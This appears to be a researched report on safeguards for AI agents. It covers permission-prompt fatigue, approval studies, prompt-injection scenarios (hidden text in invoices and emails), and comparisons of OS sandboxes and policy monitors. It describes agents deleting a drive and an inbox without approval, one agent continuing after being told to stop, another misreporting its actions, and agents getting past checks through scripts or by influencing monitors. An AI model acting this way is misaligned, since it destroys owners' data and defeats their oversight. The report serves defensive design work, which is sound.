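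The share of sessions with a prompt fell much less, from 50% to 33%, according to OSNews' *Rethinking User Account Control*. One reason may be that Windows itself caused 40% of the prompts. Microsoft addressed this in Windows 7 by merging prompts that used to appear one after another during file operations, letting people install updates and view settings without a prompt, and replacing Vista's on/off switch with several levels, according to its *What's New in User Account Control*. Computerworld reported that Microsoft expected about 29% fewer prompts.

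The decline is good evidence that the prompts pushed developers to write programs that need less access, which was one of Microsoft's aims. OSNews took the decline as proof that the feature was working perfectly, but the data covers only how often prompts appeared, not whether anyone read the ones that remained.

### What developers approve

The largest published figures on agents' prompts come from Anthropic and concern Claude Code, its agent for programmers. Claude Code originally asked by default before running most commands or changing files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of these prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

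A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 3% of an agent's commands were bad and users refused exactly those, they would also approve 97%. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't approve every kind of request so readily. But a plan is easier to read than a shell command, and people may reject a plan because they have thought of something better.

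Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

These are Anthropic's own figures, published to justify replacing most prompts with auto mode, in which an AI model checks each action instead. The checker blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from those who finished sooner. Anthropic was more cautious in its earlier post, where it reported that the checker missed 17% of 52 real cases in which its agent had overstepped.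 It called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

Evidence from outside the company suggests the problem extends beyond one product. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and people's files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they gradually became less careful and sometimes skipped the review when short of time.

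A sandbox can reduce the number of permission prompts, because the agent doesn't need to ask before acting within the sandbox's limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. This figure also describes developers, whose work fits inside one project folder more easily than a family's messages and bookings would.

### Habituation, with numbers

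Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something that keeps happening without consequence. If an owner sees 50 prompts a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, the owner would see 18,250 prompts a year, including about 18 harmful ones, or one every 20 days. The rate of one in 1,000 is an assumption, but the example shows how much depends on the owner's chance of noticing a harmful prompt. The first two rows of the table use the rates at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands.

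| Chance of noticing a harmful prompt | Harmful actions approved in a year | Average wait for the first | Chance of at least one within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (after 50 or more prompts) | 17.3 | 21 days | 76% |
| 17% (early in a session) | 15.1 | 24 days | 71% |
| 50% | 9.1 | 40 days | 53% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 200 days | 14% |

The calculation also shows why people stop reading the prompts. At ten seconds per prompt, the owner would spend almost three hours reading for each harmful prompt they encountered. On most days, approving every prompt without reading it saves the owner eight minutes and does no harm.

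Cutting prompts by 84% would leave this owner with eight a day. If every harmful action still reached the owner as a prompt, and the owner's chance of noticing it rose from 5% to 17%, they would approve about 15 harmful actions a year instead of 17. If the sandbox also blocked half of the harmful actions, the number would fall to between seven and eight. So fewer prompts help somewhat by saving attention, but a limit that stops harmful actions without asking the owner helps more.

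### People supervising an everyday assistant

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the study whose setup most resembles a phone assistant. It analysed data from 113 people in the United States, none of them in the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the person had asked for. The prompts described each action in plain language, including any amount, recipient or data involved.

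The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. Thirty let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, and seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Some may have wanted the phone call, so approving it wasn't necessarily an oversight.

Yan's participants did far better than Anthropic's testers, who refused 13.6%. Plain language probably helped. But more than a third of the actions in the simulated day were out of bounds, so participants had good reason to keep reading the prompts, and they saw only 18 of them. An owner who sees one harmful prompt in 1,000 would probably do worse.

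Another 35 participants first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Windows and Gemini offer owners almost the same three choices. Participants chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, and approved 67% of the overreach they were then asked about. People who decided on each action individually approved only 40%. Overall, the rule-setters blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach. Yan recruited some of the rule-setters after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison, but it gives little support to the idea that rules make people stricter.

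Other experiments had people watch or review an agent's work. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of Magentic-UI, a research agent from Microsoft that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent guessed the youth price when it couldn't find it, and only three of those participants noticed.

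The researchers then built a review screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, each linked to the evidence. With the new screen, people who correctly found an error took about 230 seconds instead of 271. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77% with the new screen and 73% with the old one. When people wrongly accepted a bad answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new screen and 3.6 with the old one. The figures are imprecise because the study had so few participants, but they suggest that a tidy display with green check marks may reassure people more than it helps them judge the answer.

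Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested how screen-operating agents handle 16 kinds of manipulative design, such as a question worded to trick people into accepting advertising. Agents avoided more of these traps under human supervision, but supervising narrowed people's attention and added to their mental load, and the human-agent pairs still fell for some of the designs. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people used an agent for programming tasks and were often highly confident while missing its silent defects. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, found that only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed when an attacker had turned their agent against them.

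### When a prompt is worth having

Prompts are still useful for catching honest mistakes, because the owner often knows something that no software does, such as which Anna should get the photo. When Anthropic's checker missed a dangerous action, it had usually recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. Asking the user is the simplest way to find out. Even after making auto mode the default, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

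A prompt can also create a record of consent. If an owner disputes an order, a record of what the screen showed and what the owner tapped is better evidence than a guess about what they meant. The record has to include the displayed details, since "approved" alone shows only that somebody tapped a button. Such a record can also be used unfairly to blame an owner for approving a prompt that nobody could have understood.

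The timing of a prompt matters as much as its wording. A prompt shown just before the agent sends a message or deletes files covers one specific action, unlike the Windows request for access to six folders, and it can still prevent the harm. Such prompts can also be rare, as Apple intends its risk-triggered prompts to be.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) proposes asking the owner about changes to the terms of the delegation rather than about individual actions. An agent sorting photos, for example, could work without interruption until it needed to open the address book or delete something, neither of which the owner had mentioned. The owner would get fewer questions, but somebody still has to write software that recognises when the terms have changed.

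### What a good prompt shows

Even a careful reader may not find the problem in an ordinary permission prompt. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Hidden text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is harmless, so the user has no reason to refuse.

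Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each version. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
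| Also the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last version showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the action would send it to the auditor. The user had to compare this with the original instruction. The advantage over the log is uncertain: the adjusted estimate is 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful approvals, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. The gain from adding information is much larger. At 33 seconds each, 50 prompts a day would take almost half an hour, so a prompt this thorough makes sense only for a few serious actions.

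The study and the reports of failed prompts suggest that a prompt should include:

- the owner's original request, in their own words;
- the exact action, with the recipient's number, the amount, or the number of items;
- the combined effect of this action and earlier steps, including where the content came from;
- whether the owner can undo it, as *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends;
- a way to inspect the evidence, with anything unknown marked as unknown.

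For the photo errand, a prompt could show the picture above the line "Send to Anna Berg, mobile ending 204. You can't undo this once she has seen it." Its buttons could be labelled "Send" and "Don't send", which are harder to misread than "OK" and "Cancel". A spoken confirmation can convey much less of this.

### Who should write the text

The agent's model shouldn't write the approval prompt, because a hijacked model could describe a theft as a backup. A model can also misreport its own actions without an attacker. In one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' sessions, a participant ordering food believed the agent's log, which recorded three items added to the basket when the basket contained only two.

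Anthropic applies a similar rule to its automatic checker, which reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but never the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't "talk the classifier into making a bad call". Because people can be talked into things too, Hossain and colleagues take the text of their approval prompt from a separate recorder that logs what each tool call actually did. Approval covers only the details shown, and the system checks again if they change afterwards. SafeBreach's later attack on Gemini worked because the assistant didn't tie the owner's answer to a particular action.

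Ordinary code can fill in a fixed template with the name of the function, the recipient and the file. Apple's intents and Android's AppFunctions make this fairly easy, because their inputs have declared types. But an attacker may control some of those inputs. A file named "Approved by your bank", for example, would put the attacker's words in the template. The system should display such text as a quotation, clearly separate from its own wording, and shouldn't let a long name push important details off the screen.

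Translating technical actions into plain language is harder without a model. Yan tested a model that sorted tools by consequence, using their names and descriptions. When Yan simulated a ban on each category in turn, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools the ban should have covered. Hossain and colleagues' recorder detected 89.2% of 120 steps that broke the user's instructions, so roughly one in nine would have reached the person without the warning facts.

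Screen automation is the hardest case because Android receives only taps. The safest text to show the owner in this case is probably the app's own. If Gemini stops at the checkout and hands over the real page, the owner reads the shop's list of items, address and total instead of the agent's summary.

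## Two accidents: a wiped drive and an emptied inbox

In two widely reported accidents, in November 2025 and February 2026, AI agents deleted a man's files and a woman's email, apparently without prompting them for approval. Neither accident involved an attacker. Limiting which files the agent could access would have prevented most of the damage in the first accident but none in the second, because that agent deleted mail on a server.

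### How Antigravity erased a drive

Google launched Antigravity, a program in which AI agents write and run code, on 18 November 2025, and promoted it to hobbyists as well as professionals. The AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D* (2026) dates the accident to nine days after the launch. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) identifies the user as Tassos M, a photographer and graphic designer from Greece who knew a little HTML, CSS and JavaScript. He wanted a program that would let him rate his photos and sort them into folders by rating.

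Windows Central's *This is a critical failure on my part* and How-To Geek's *Google Antigravity IDE deleted someone's entire drive* (2025) give the sequence:

1. Tassos had to restart the server that ran his unfinished app, which meant clearing its cache of temporary files. He asked the agent to do it.
2. The agent ran the Windows command `rmdir /s /q d:\`. Rmdir removes a folder, "/s" extends the removal to everything inside it, and "/q" turns off the question Windows would otherwise ask first.
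3. The path should have led to a cache folder inside the project. It led to the top of the D: drive, so Windows deleted the drive's contents, bypassing the Recycle Bin.
4. Tassos found the drive empty and asked the agent whether he had ever given it permission to do that. The agent replied that he had not, and apologized.

Tassos was running the agent in Turbo mode. According to Google's *Agent Modes / Settings*, Turbo runs every terminal command without asking, except those on a deny list that the user can edit. In the "Off" setting, the agent asks before running any command that isn't on an allow list, and in "Auto" it decides when to ask. Tassos accepted part of the blame for choosing Turbo, but thought Google was also at fault for building a tool with no guard against obviously dangerous commands.

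The same page describes a default that limits the agent to files in its workspace and in Antigravity's own folder. Tassos said the program never asked him for access to the whole drive. If the default was in place that November, it presumably covered only the agent's built-in tools for viewing and editing files. Rmdir is built into the Windows command shell, so it didn't go through those tools, and it ran with all of Tassos's permissions.

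Recovery software salvaged little of the lost media. The Register reports that he had most of the files on another drive, though some coverage left the impression that he had lost everything. Google said it was "actively investigating" the report but doesn't appear to have published any findings.

Almost all the evidence comes from Tassos's Reddit post, his 11-minute video showing the agent's console, and his answers to The Register. The command is well documented in the logs, but its cause is less certain. The explanation that the agent misread a path comes from the agent's own review of those logs, and a model can give a plausible explanation for a mistake without having found the real one.

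Other users have reported similar losses. *CRITICAL BUG*, a July 2026 post on Google's developer forum, describes a user telling Antigravity to delete the working folders from one session. The agent ran `rmdir /s /q \`, where the lone backslash means the top of the current drive, and wiped the C: drive. This account is weaker evidence because the user first called the loss irreversible, then reported recovering most of the files from cloud copies. The user also blamed default settings for the missing approval prompt, while describing how a long run of successful prompts "conditions the user to click 'approve.'"

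### The file rule that would have stopped it

Tassos needed a rule that any program the agent starts may change files only in the project folder. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has one, according to *Inside the Codex Sandbox* (Vaughan, 2026). In its "workspace-write" mode, commands can write only to the current folder and any others the user has added. On Windows, Codex enforces this with access control lists and restricted tokens. Windows attaches a token to a running program to record the program's rights.

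Under that rule, rmdir would still have started at the top of the D: drive and tried to delete each folder in turn. Windows would have checked the program's token against each folder's permissions and refused the deletions it didn't allow, whatever the agent had meant to type. The project folder would probably still have been deleted, since the agent had to be able to change it. Tassos would then have lost an unfinished app that he had been building in Antigravity for at most nine days, instead of the whole drive. A container policy that made only the project folder writable would have had the same effect.

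A separate account for the agent might not have been enough, because every signed-in user can usually change the contents of a second drive, just as they can with a folder created directly on C:. The rule therefore has to list the folders the agent may change.

The folder list also has to be short. Tassos's app was meant to move photos between folders, so he would eventually have had to test it on some. If he had added his photo library to the list for the test, a bad command could have deleted the library. Testing on copies in the project folder would have avoided that risk.

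This kind of limit doesn't require more prompts. Cursor's *Terminal* describes a coding agent whose commands run automatically but stay confined to the workspace, which offers the convenience of Turbo mode with far less risk. On Windows, Cursor needs the Windows Subsystem for Linux to do this. The code editor Zed also sandboxes its agent's commands, but the company warns that the sandboxes can be weaker on Windows than on Linux and macOS under some conditions.

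A list of dangerous commands offers weaker protection than a folder rule. The terminal program Warp asks for confirmation before running any command on its denylist, even if the user has chosen "Always allow", and the default list includes rm, the Unix command for deleting files. An entry for rmdir would have triggered a confirmation request in Tassos's case. But a denylist checks the text of a command, so it could miss a Python script that deletes a folder without containing the word "rmdir". A folder rule would stop that script too.

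Google has since added a sandbox to Antigravity, but some users have had trouble with it. At first it was off by default and worked only on Macs, according to documentation quoted by the blogger DeepakNess. He turned it on, but it repeatedly prompted him to run a command to fix file ownership, so he turned it off again. In spring 2026, a user complained in *[Bug] Error executing cascade step* that Antigravity could no longer run any commands on Windows because it didn't support sandboxing there. By July, Windows had a sandboxed terminal, but it kept breaking other apps, another user reported in *[CRITICAL][BUG] Gemini in Sandbox Fails to Run or Acess env Variables*. These are individual complaints, but they suggest why people turn sandboxes off.

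In Google's current beginners' guide, each project is tied to folders the user chooses and has its own security settings. The user can still remove the limits. When a forum user, x43, complained about constant permission requests in *Antigravity Turbo Mode Broken*, the first advice in the reply was to switch the security mode from "Sandboxed" to "Full access".

### How OpenClaw deleted an inbox

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to help manage her email. It ran on a Mac mini at her home, and she messaged it from her phone. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete from her inbox, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had followed such instructions for weeks on a small test inbox, according to TechBriefly (2026).

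The agent started deleting email from Yue's real inbox. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshots, in which the agent runs one command after another against her mail. A comment in one command describes a "nuclear option" of moving everything older than 15 February to the trash unless it was on a list of messages to keep. Another comment is an instruction to keep looping until everything old is gone. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was happening, and she told the agent to stop three times in the next three minutes, but the commands kept coming. She ran to the Mac mini and, according to HackerNoon, killed the agent's processes there.

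TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 of Yue's emails, while Gizmodo reports that it deleted her entire inbox. Both rely on her posts, as does The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), contains an AI-generated summary of the story, so it isn't independent confirmation. Still, the screenshots show the commands and the ignored messages, and the story embarrassed Yue professionally, so she had little reason to invent it. It is less clear how much mail she permanently lost.

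### Why "ask me first" was not a safeguard

Yue says the size of her real inbox triggered compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The agent program sends the model the conversation so far, including every email it has read. When the text approaches the limit, the program compacts it by replacing the older part with a summary. Yue believes her instruction disappeared in that step.

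Suppose, for illustration, that an email takes 500 tokens and the context window holds 200,000. Four hundred emails would fill it. A ten-token instruction would then be 0.005% of the text, and the summary would have to preserve it exactly, including the word "don't". Vermorel, in *Context Window Compaction and Agent Safety*, considers bulk data operations the riskiest case. They fill the window fastest, and a mistake in one affects many items at once. This would also explain why Yue could learn so little about the large inbox from weeks of success on a small one.

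The instruction would not have been a reliable safeguard even if compaction had preserved it. An instruction is text that makes the model more likely to take some actions and less likely to take others, whereas an enforced check is code outside the model that must allow an action before it happens. If OpenClaw had held every deletion until its own code recorded a "yes" from Yue, compaction would have made no difference, because that code doesn't depend on the conversation. One test for an enforced check is whether the action would still fail if the model ignored everything the owner had written.

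Compaction doesn't obviously explain why Yue's later messages failed, since they were the newest text in the conversation. OpenClaw may have held them back until the agent finished its current run, or the model may have processed them and continued anyway. Killing the processes worked because it didn't depend on how the model handled a message. An agent that people control from a phone should have a stop button there that kills its processes.

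By August 2026, OpenClaw offered permission modes that its own software enforces for each session. In "guarded" mode, a person reviews any command that isn't on an allowlist. That would probably have stopped the deletions, unless Yue had allowlisted her mail program so that the agent could read messages without asking. If the list matched only the program's name, this would have let the agent delete messages too.

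### Why limits on local files would not have helped

Her mail was on Google's servers, and the agent reached it through a command-line program called gog. The strictest file rule that still let the agent do its job would have allowed it to run gog, use the saved sign-in and connect to Google, but not to change files outside its own folder. The agent could still have deleted the mail, because that didn't require changing any file on the Mac.

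A network rule would not have helped either. Listing messages and moving them to the trash both require requests to Google, so a rule that blocked the second would also have blocked the first. xAI's *Sandbox* distinguishes permissions, which determine whether a tool call runs, from the sandbox, which limits what an approved call can do. A request to a mail server takes effect outside the sandbox, so the server has to apply the limit.

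The mail service could have limited the damage in several ways.

| Control | What would have happened to Yue's mail | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Every deletion would have failed | She would have had to delete the mail herself |
| Confirmation of an exact list | Nothing would have gone until she approved the list | A list of 200 messages is tedious to check |
| Limit on bulk deletion | The loss would have stopped at the limit | A real clean-up would take longer |
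| Trash folder that the agent can't empty | She could have restored the messages | She would have to notice before the service emptied it |

Read-only access suited her request best, because she had asked only for suggestions. Gmail lets a program request permission to read mail but not change it. With read-only access, the agent could still have misunderstood her or lost her instruction, but the worst result would have been a bad list of suggestions.

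Once Yue wanted the agent to carry out its suggestions, a confirmation would have been the better choice, but the mail service would have had to require it. A warning in the Gmail app wouldn't have appeared, because the agent didn't use the app. The service could use Yue's phone to show her the list of messages it was about to delete, delete only those messages once she approved, and require a new approval if the list changed.

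A limit on the number of deletions is cruder, but it doesn't rely on anyone reading carefully. One of the agent's searches asked for up to 20 messages at a time. If it also deleted them in batches of 20, removing 200 took ten rounds, and a limit of 20 deletions an hour would have stopped it after the first. Yue was objecting within minutes, so she would have had plenty of time to reach the Mac mini.

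She may already have had the last protection in the table. The commands in her screenshots refer to trashing messages, and Gmail normally keeps trashed mail for 30 days. She doesn't say in her posts whether she recovered the messages, but she could have if the commands only moved them to the trash. Tassos's computer had a Recycle Bin too, but rmdir doesn't use it. Gmail's trash is harder to bypass because permanent deletion requires broader access to the account than an agent needs to tidy an inbox.

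## Is containment by the operating system more robust than safeguards inside apps?

The five designs differ in who decides that an action is risky and in what holds the agent to that decision.

| Design | Who decides that an action is risky | What enforces the decision | What happens when the model is deceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows agent workspace | The owner, when sharing folders; Copilot Actions, for single steps | Windows, through the agent's account and session | The agent can misuse the shared folders and the internet, but can't reach most of the owner's profile |
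| Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) | The developer, in a policy written beforehand; company administrators can add limits | Windows, for code inside the container | The code can do whatever the policy allows |
| Siri AI | Apple's risk evaluation; the app's developer can add a prompt | The system, before the app's code starts | A risky action probably leads to a prompt, and the owner has to refuse |
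| Gemini on Android | The owner, when a session starts; after that, mostly Gemini | Android, for the session; Gemini, for pauses before risky steps | Gemini may skip the pause, and Android carries out the taps |
| Alexa+ | Amazon, in its rules on confirmation | Amazon's servers and the partner's | The customer has to notice the mistake when Alexa reads the details back |

Windows checks whether an account or container may use a file but doesn't rate the action itself, so it treats a deletion the owner wanted the same way as one requested in a stranger's email. Siri AI is the only design here with a documented system component that rates each action just before it runs.

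### One hostile email in all five designs

Suppose an owner asks for a summary of the day's email. One message looks like a note from a hotel but contains hidden text telling the agent to delete last summer's photos, send a scan of the owner's passport to a stranger and cancel Friday's hotel booking. Assume every agent can read the email and its model obeys the hidden text. For MXC, assume the whole agent runs in a container. The container's policy allows connections to the mail server and changes to one folder of summaries, and blocks all other personal folders and websites.

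| Design | Delete the photos | Send out the passport scan | Cancel the hotel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows agent workspace | Misses it if the agent already has the six folders; otherwise asks for access | Misses it if the agent already has the six folders; otherwise asks for access | Stops it, unless the owner has signed in to the hotel's site inside the workspace |
| MXC | Stops it | Stops it if the scan is in a folder; misses it if the scan is attached to an old email | Stops it on the hotel's website; misses a cancellation sent by email |
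| Siri AI | Probably asks | Probably asks | Asks if the system or the hotel app's developer treats cancelling as risky |
| Gemini on Android | Asks if Gemini recognises the risk | Asks if Gemini recognises the risk | Asks if Gemini recognises the risk; Android may also ask before a session starts |
| Alexa+ | Probably can't reach the photos | Probably can't reach the scan | Asks aloud |

The workspace protects the hotel booking better than the files on the PC, even though Windows controls only the files. The agent's account has no access to the owner's browser sign-ins, so the agent isn't signed in as the owner on the hotel's site. But if the owner once chose "Allow always" to get the Downloads folder sorted, that choice also shared the photos in Pictures and the passport scan in Documents.

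MXC protects the photos best because its policy doesn't list them, so the agent has no access. The agent must be able to reach the mail server, though, and that permission is enough to let it forward an old attachment or write to the hotel. If the owner also wanted the agent to file attachments in Documents, the developer would have to open that folder, which would also give the agent access to the scan there.

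Siri AI's prompt would appear in the middle of an email summary, making it easier for the user to recognise that something is wrong. A prompt is less certain for the hotel, because an intent that follows no schema may not have one unless the developer wrote it. Gemini's safeguards depend largely on the route it takes. Google describes its confirmations for risky email and calendar operations as deterministic, but during screen automation the deceived model may also decide when to pause.

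When a design asks the owner to approve an action, protection depends on the owner's answer. In Yan's experiment, people asked to approve each action individually blocked about 60% of the ones that went too far. If an owner refused each of three prompts at that rate, independently, all three actions would be blocked only 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). The real figure would probably be higher, because a strange first prompt should make the owner more suspicious of the second. But an attacker who wants only the passport scan needs only one approval.

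### The case for the operating system

An operating-system limit applies to every route a program can take to a file. A check inside an agent's own program usually covers only the tool calls that the model makes through it. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is forbidden to run `git commit`, which records a change in a project's history, but can still run a script it wrote earlier that contains the command. The check examines the request to run the script, not the commands that the script runs. The command that wiped the D: drive probably got past Antigravity's file restrictions in a similar way.

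*Permission Denied* (2026) describes Boundary-Bench, which puts coding agents under limits that Linux enforces on network access, files and privileges. Every program the agent starts inherits the limits, so starting another program doesn't get around them. The benchmark tightens the limits in three stages and measures how the agents' success and costs change. This is useful because people tend to switch off limits that keep an agent from finishing its work.

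An operating system could limit every agent on a device in this way, but MXC, the Windows registry and Siri AI's risk evaluation cover only the agents that use them.

Another argument for containment by the operating system is that a model can't switch it off. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) supports this with experiments on three command-line agents already in use. It reports that one tool enforced a boundary that the next one lacked, a resumed session accepted a forged record, and a process kept running after it was reported stopped. A monitor based on a language model had to judge text that the agent controlled, so the agent could influence the monitor's judgment. File permissions don't have this weakness, because Windows enforces them without reading the agent's reasons for requesting a file.

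This argument holds for the model, but people can still remove the limit. A developer can run MXC in permissive mode, and owners have turned off sandboxes that got in their way. A hijacked agent could also keep failing until a frustrated owner grants it more access. A limit that allows ordinary work is therefore safer in practice than a stricter one that the owner turns off.

Platform safeguards are also supposed to protect people from careless developers. Apple's minimum lock-screen rules for standard actions do this. MXC has no such minimum for home users, so an employee whose company sets limits through Intune has some protection at work that they wouldn't have at home.

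### What apps and online services know

Apps have information that the operating system lacks. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) contrasts a guard, which checks a proposed tool call before it runs, with a sandbox, which reacts when the running tool tries to use a file or the network. For the hostile email, a guard could examine a call that reads "send passport.pdf to this address". The sandbox would detect only an attempt to open a file and then a connection to the mail server, both of which may be part of ordinary work.

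To measure how often this matters, Zheng and colleagues collected 2,116 statements from the instruction files that 64 popular software projects give to coding agents. They found that 1,361 were rules. AI agents sorted the statements, and people checked a sample of 100.

| What a check would need in order to enforce the rule | Share of rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A single event in the operating system, such as a command or a file access | 29% | Never push to the main branch directly |
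| Several events, in order or linked by a flow of data | 16% | Run all the tests before committing |
| The contents of files | 38% | Use one way of declaring variables over another |
| An understanding of reasoning, communication or style | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making changes |

An operating system could enforce about 45% of the rules from events alone, but most rules weren't specific enough to enforce as written. Of the 1,127 rules about observable actions or file contents, only 26.4% included all the information needed to check them. Another 64.2% depended on knowledge of the project, such as which command runs the tests, and 9.4% depended on the current task, such as a rule that forbids something "without approval". Household rules differ from those of software projects, but a rule like "don't delete the good photos" is at least as vague as "run the tests".

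Services can also determine which actions are reversible. A hotel's server has a record of whether Friday's booking is refundable, and it could hold a cancellation for an hour before releasing the room. A mail service can detect that an account which normally deletes ten messages a day has just tried to delete 200. Neither Windows nor Android has that information unless the service provides it.

But a service may not know what prompted a request. The hotel receives a valid cancellation from the customer's account and can't tell that a stranger's email prompted it. The florist that sells through Alexa+ has the same problem, since Amazon's final request doesn't include what the customer said. The assistant has the conversation, so it can more easily notice that the owner asked for a summary and the agent is cancelling a hotel booking.

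The term "app-level safeguard" also covers checks in two very different places. A check in the agent's own program runs next to the model, often under the same account, and a setting such as Antigravity's Turbo mode can remove it. A check on the hotel's server runs on another company's machine, where neither the model nor anything on the owner's PC can alter it. In that respect it is as well protected from the agent as a check in the Windows kernel. A comparison between operating systems and apps therefore groups some of the strongest checks with some of the weakest.

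A safeguard's robustness depends less on whether it sits in the operating system or an app than on whether it runs where the agent can't change it and has enough information to tell a harmful action from a normal one. Windows runs its checks where the agent can't change them, but it has little of the information needed to judge an action. A mail server can do well on both for mail, but it can't protect photos on the PC.

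### Experiments with enforcement outside the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, argues that the AI model should be treated as untrusted, and that a reference monitor outside the model should permit or reject every action according to a policy. A deletion the monitor blocks does no harm, whether the model attempted it because it was hijacked, confused or badly trained.

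In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built such a monitor between an agent and its tools. A policy lists the tools the agent may call and the inputs it may use, and ordinary code rejects any other call. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the actions in an email from Alice.

1. The first policy lets the agent search for Alice's email, and nothing else.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent mail on the chat service Slack. A language model proposes a new policy that adds tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. Because it allows more than the old policy, someone has to approve it.
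3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The policy now allows posts only to that name, which takes effect without approval because it allows less.
4. One of the recent emails contains hidden text telling the agent to forward the inbox to an attacker. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the call fails.

In Progent, a policy update takes effect automatically only if the old policy already allowed every tool call that the new one allows. Progent checks this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. If a deceived model proposes a looser policy, the solver detects the loosening and the update waits for approval.

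Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark with banking, chat, travel and office tasks. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many of its legitimate tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed.

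Those results come from a setting that automatically approved every loosening of the policy, to imitate an owner who accepts everything. The low figure therefore depended partly on the language model that wrote the policies not proposing what the attacker wanted. When a person reviewed the first policy and every loosening on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so there was little to review, but a tired owner would probably be less thorough than a reviewer in an experiment.

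The agent and the policy writer in the main tests both used GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026. Newer models resist injection better on their own. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time with no defence and 0.5% with Progent. Progent's benefit in percentage points shrinks as models improve, but it still stopped most of the attacks that would have succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 alone.

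*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that hostile text in a tool's result could cause the update mechanism to relax the limits. The solver's check answers the second objection as long as somebody refuses the bad updates, but it doesn't answer the first. Progent also doesn't block attacks that change only what the agent writes, so a misleading summary of a phishing email would get through.

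In the hotel email example, a policy for "summarise today's email" would allow reading mail and little else. Without prompting the user, it would block the agent from deleting photos, sending a scan or cancelling a booking, which is a better result than any in the earlier table. Siri AI's intents and Android's AppFunctions would suit this method because both have names and typed inputs, but screen automation wouldn't. Shi and colleagues say Progent can't yet handle agents that click on a screen, and suggest a future version might restrict clicks to certain regions.

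CaMeL, a related design, takes the task's steps and permitted data flows from the user's request, so that untrusted content can't change them. According to Shi and colleagues, it requires changes inside the agent and affects how well the agent completes its tasks. For example, if the user asks the agent to do whatever Alice's email says, CaMeL can't get the steps from the request alone.

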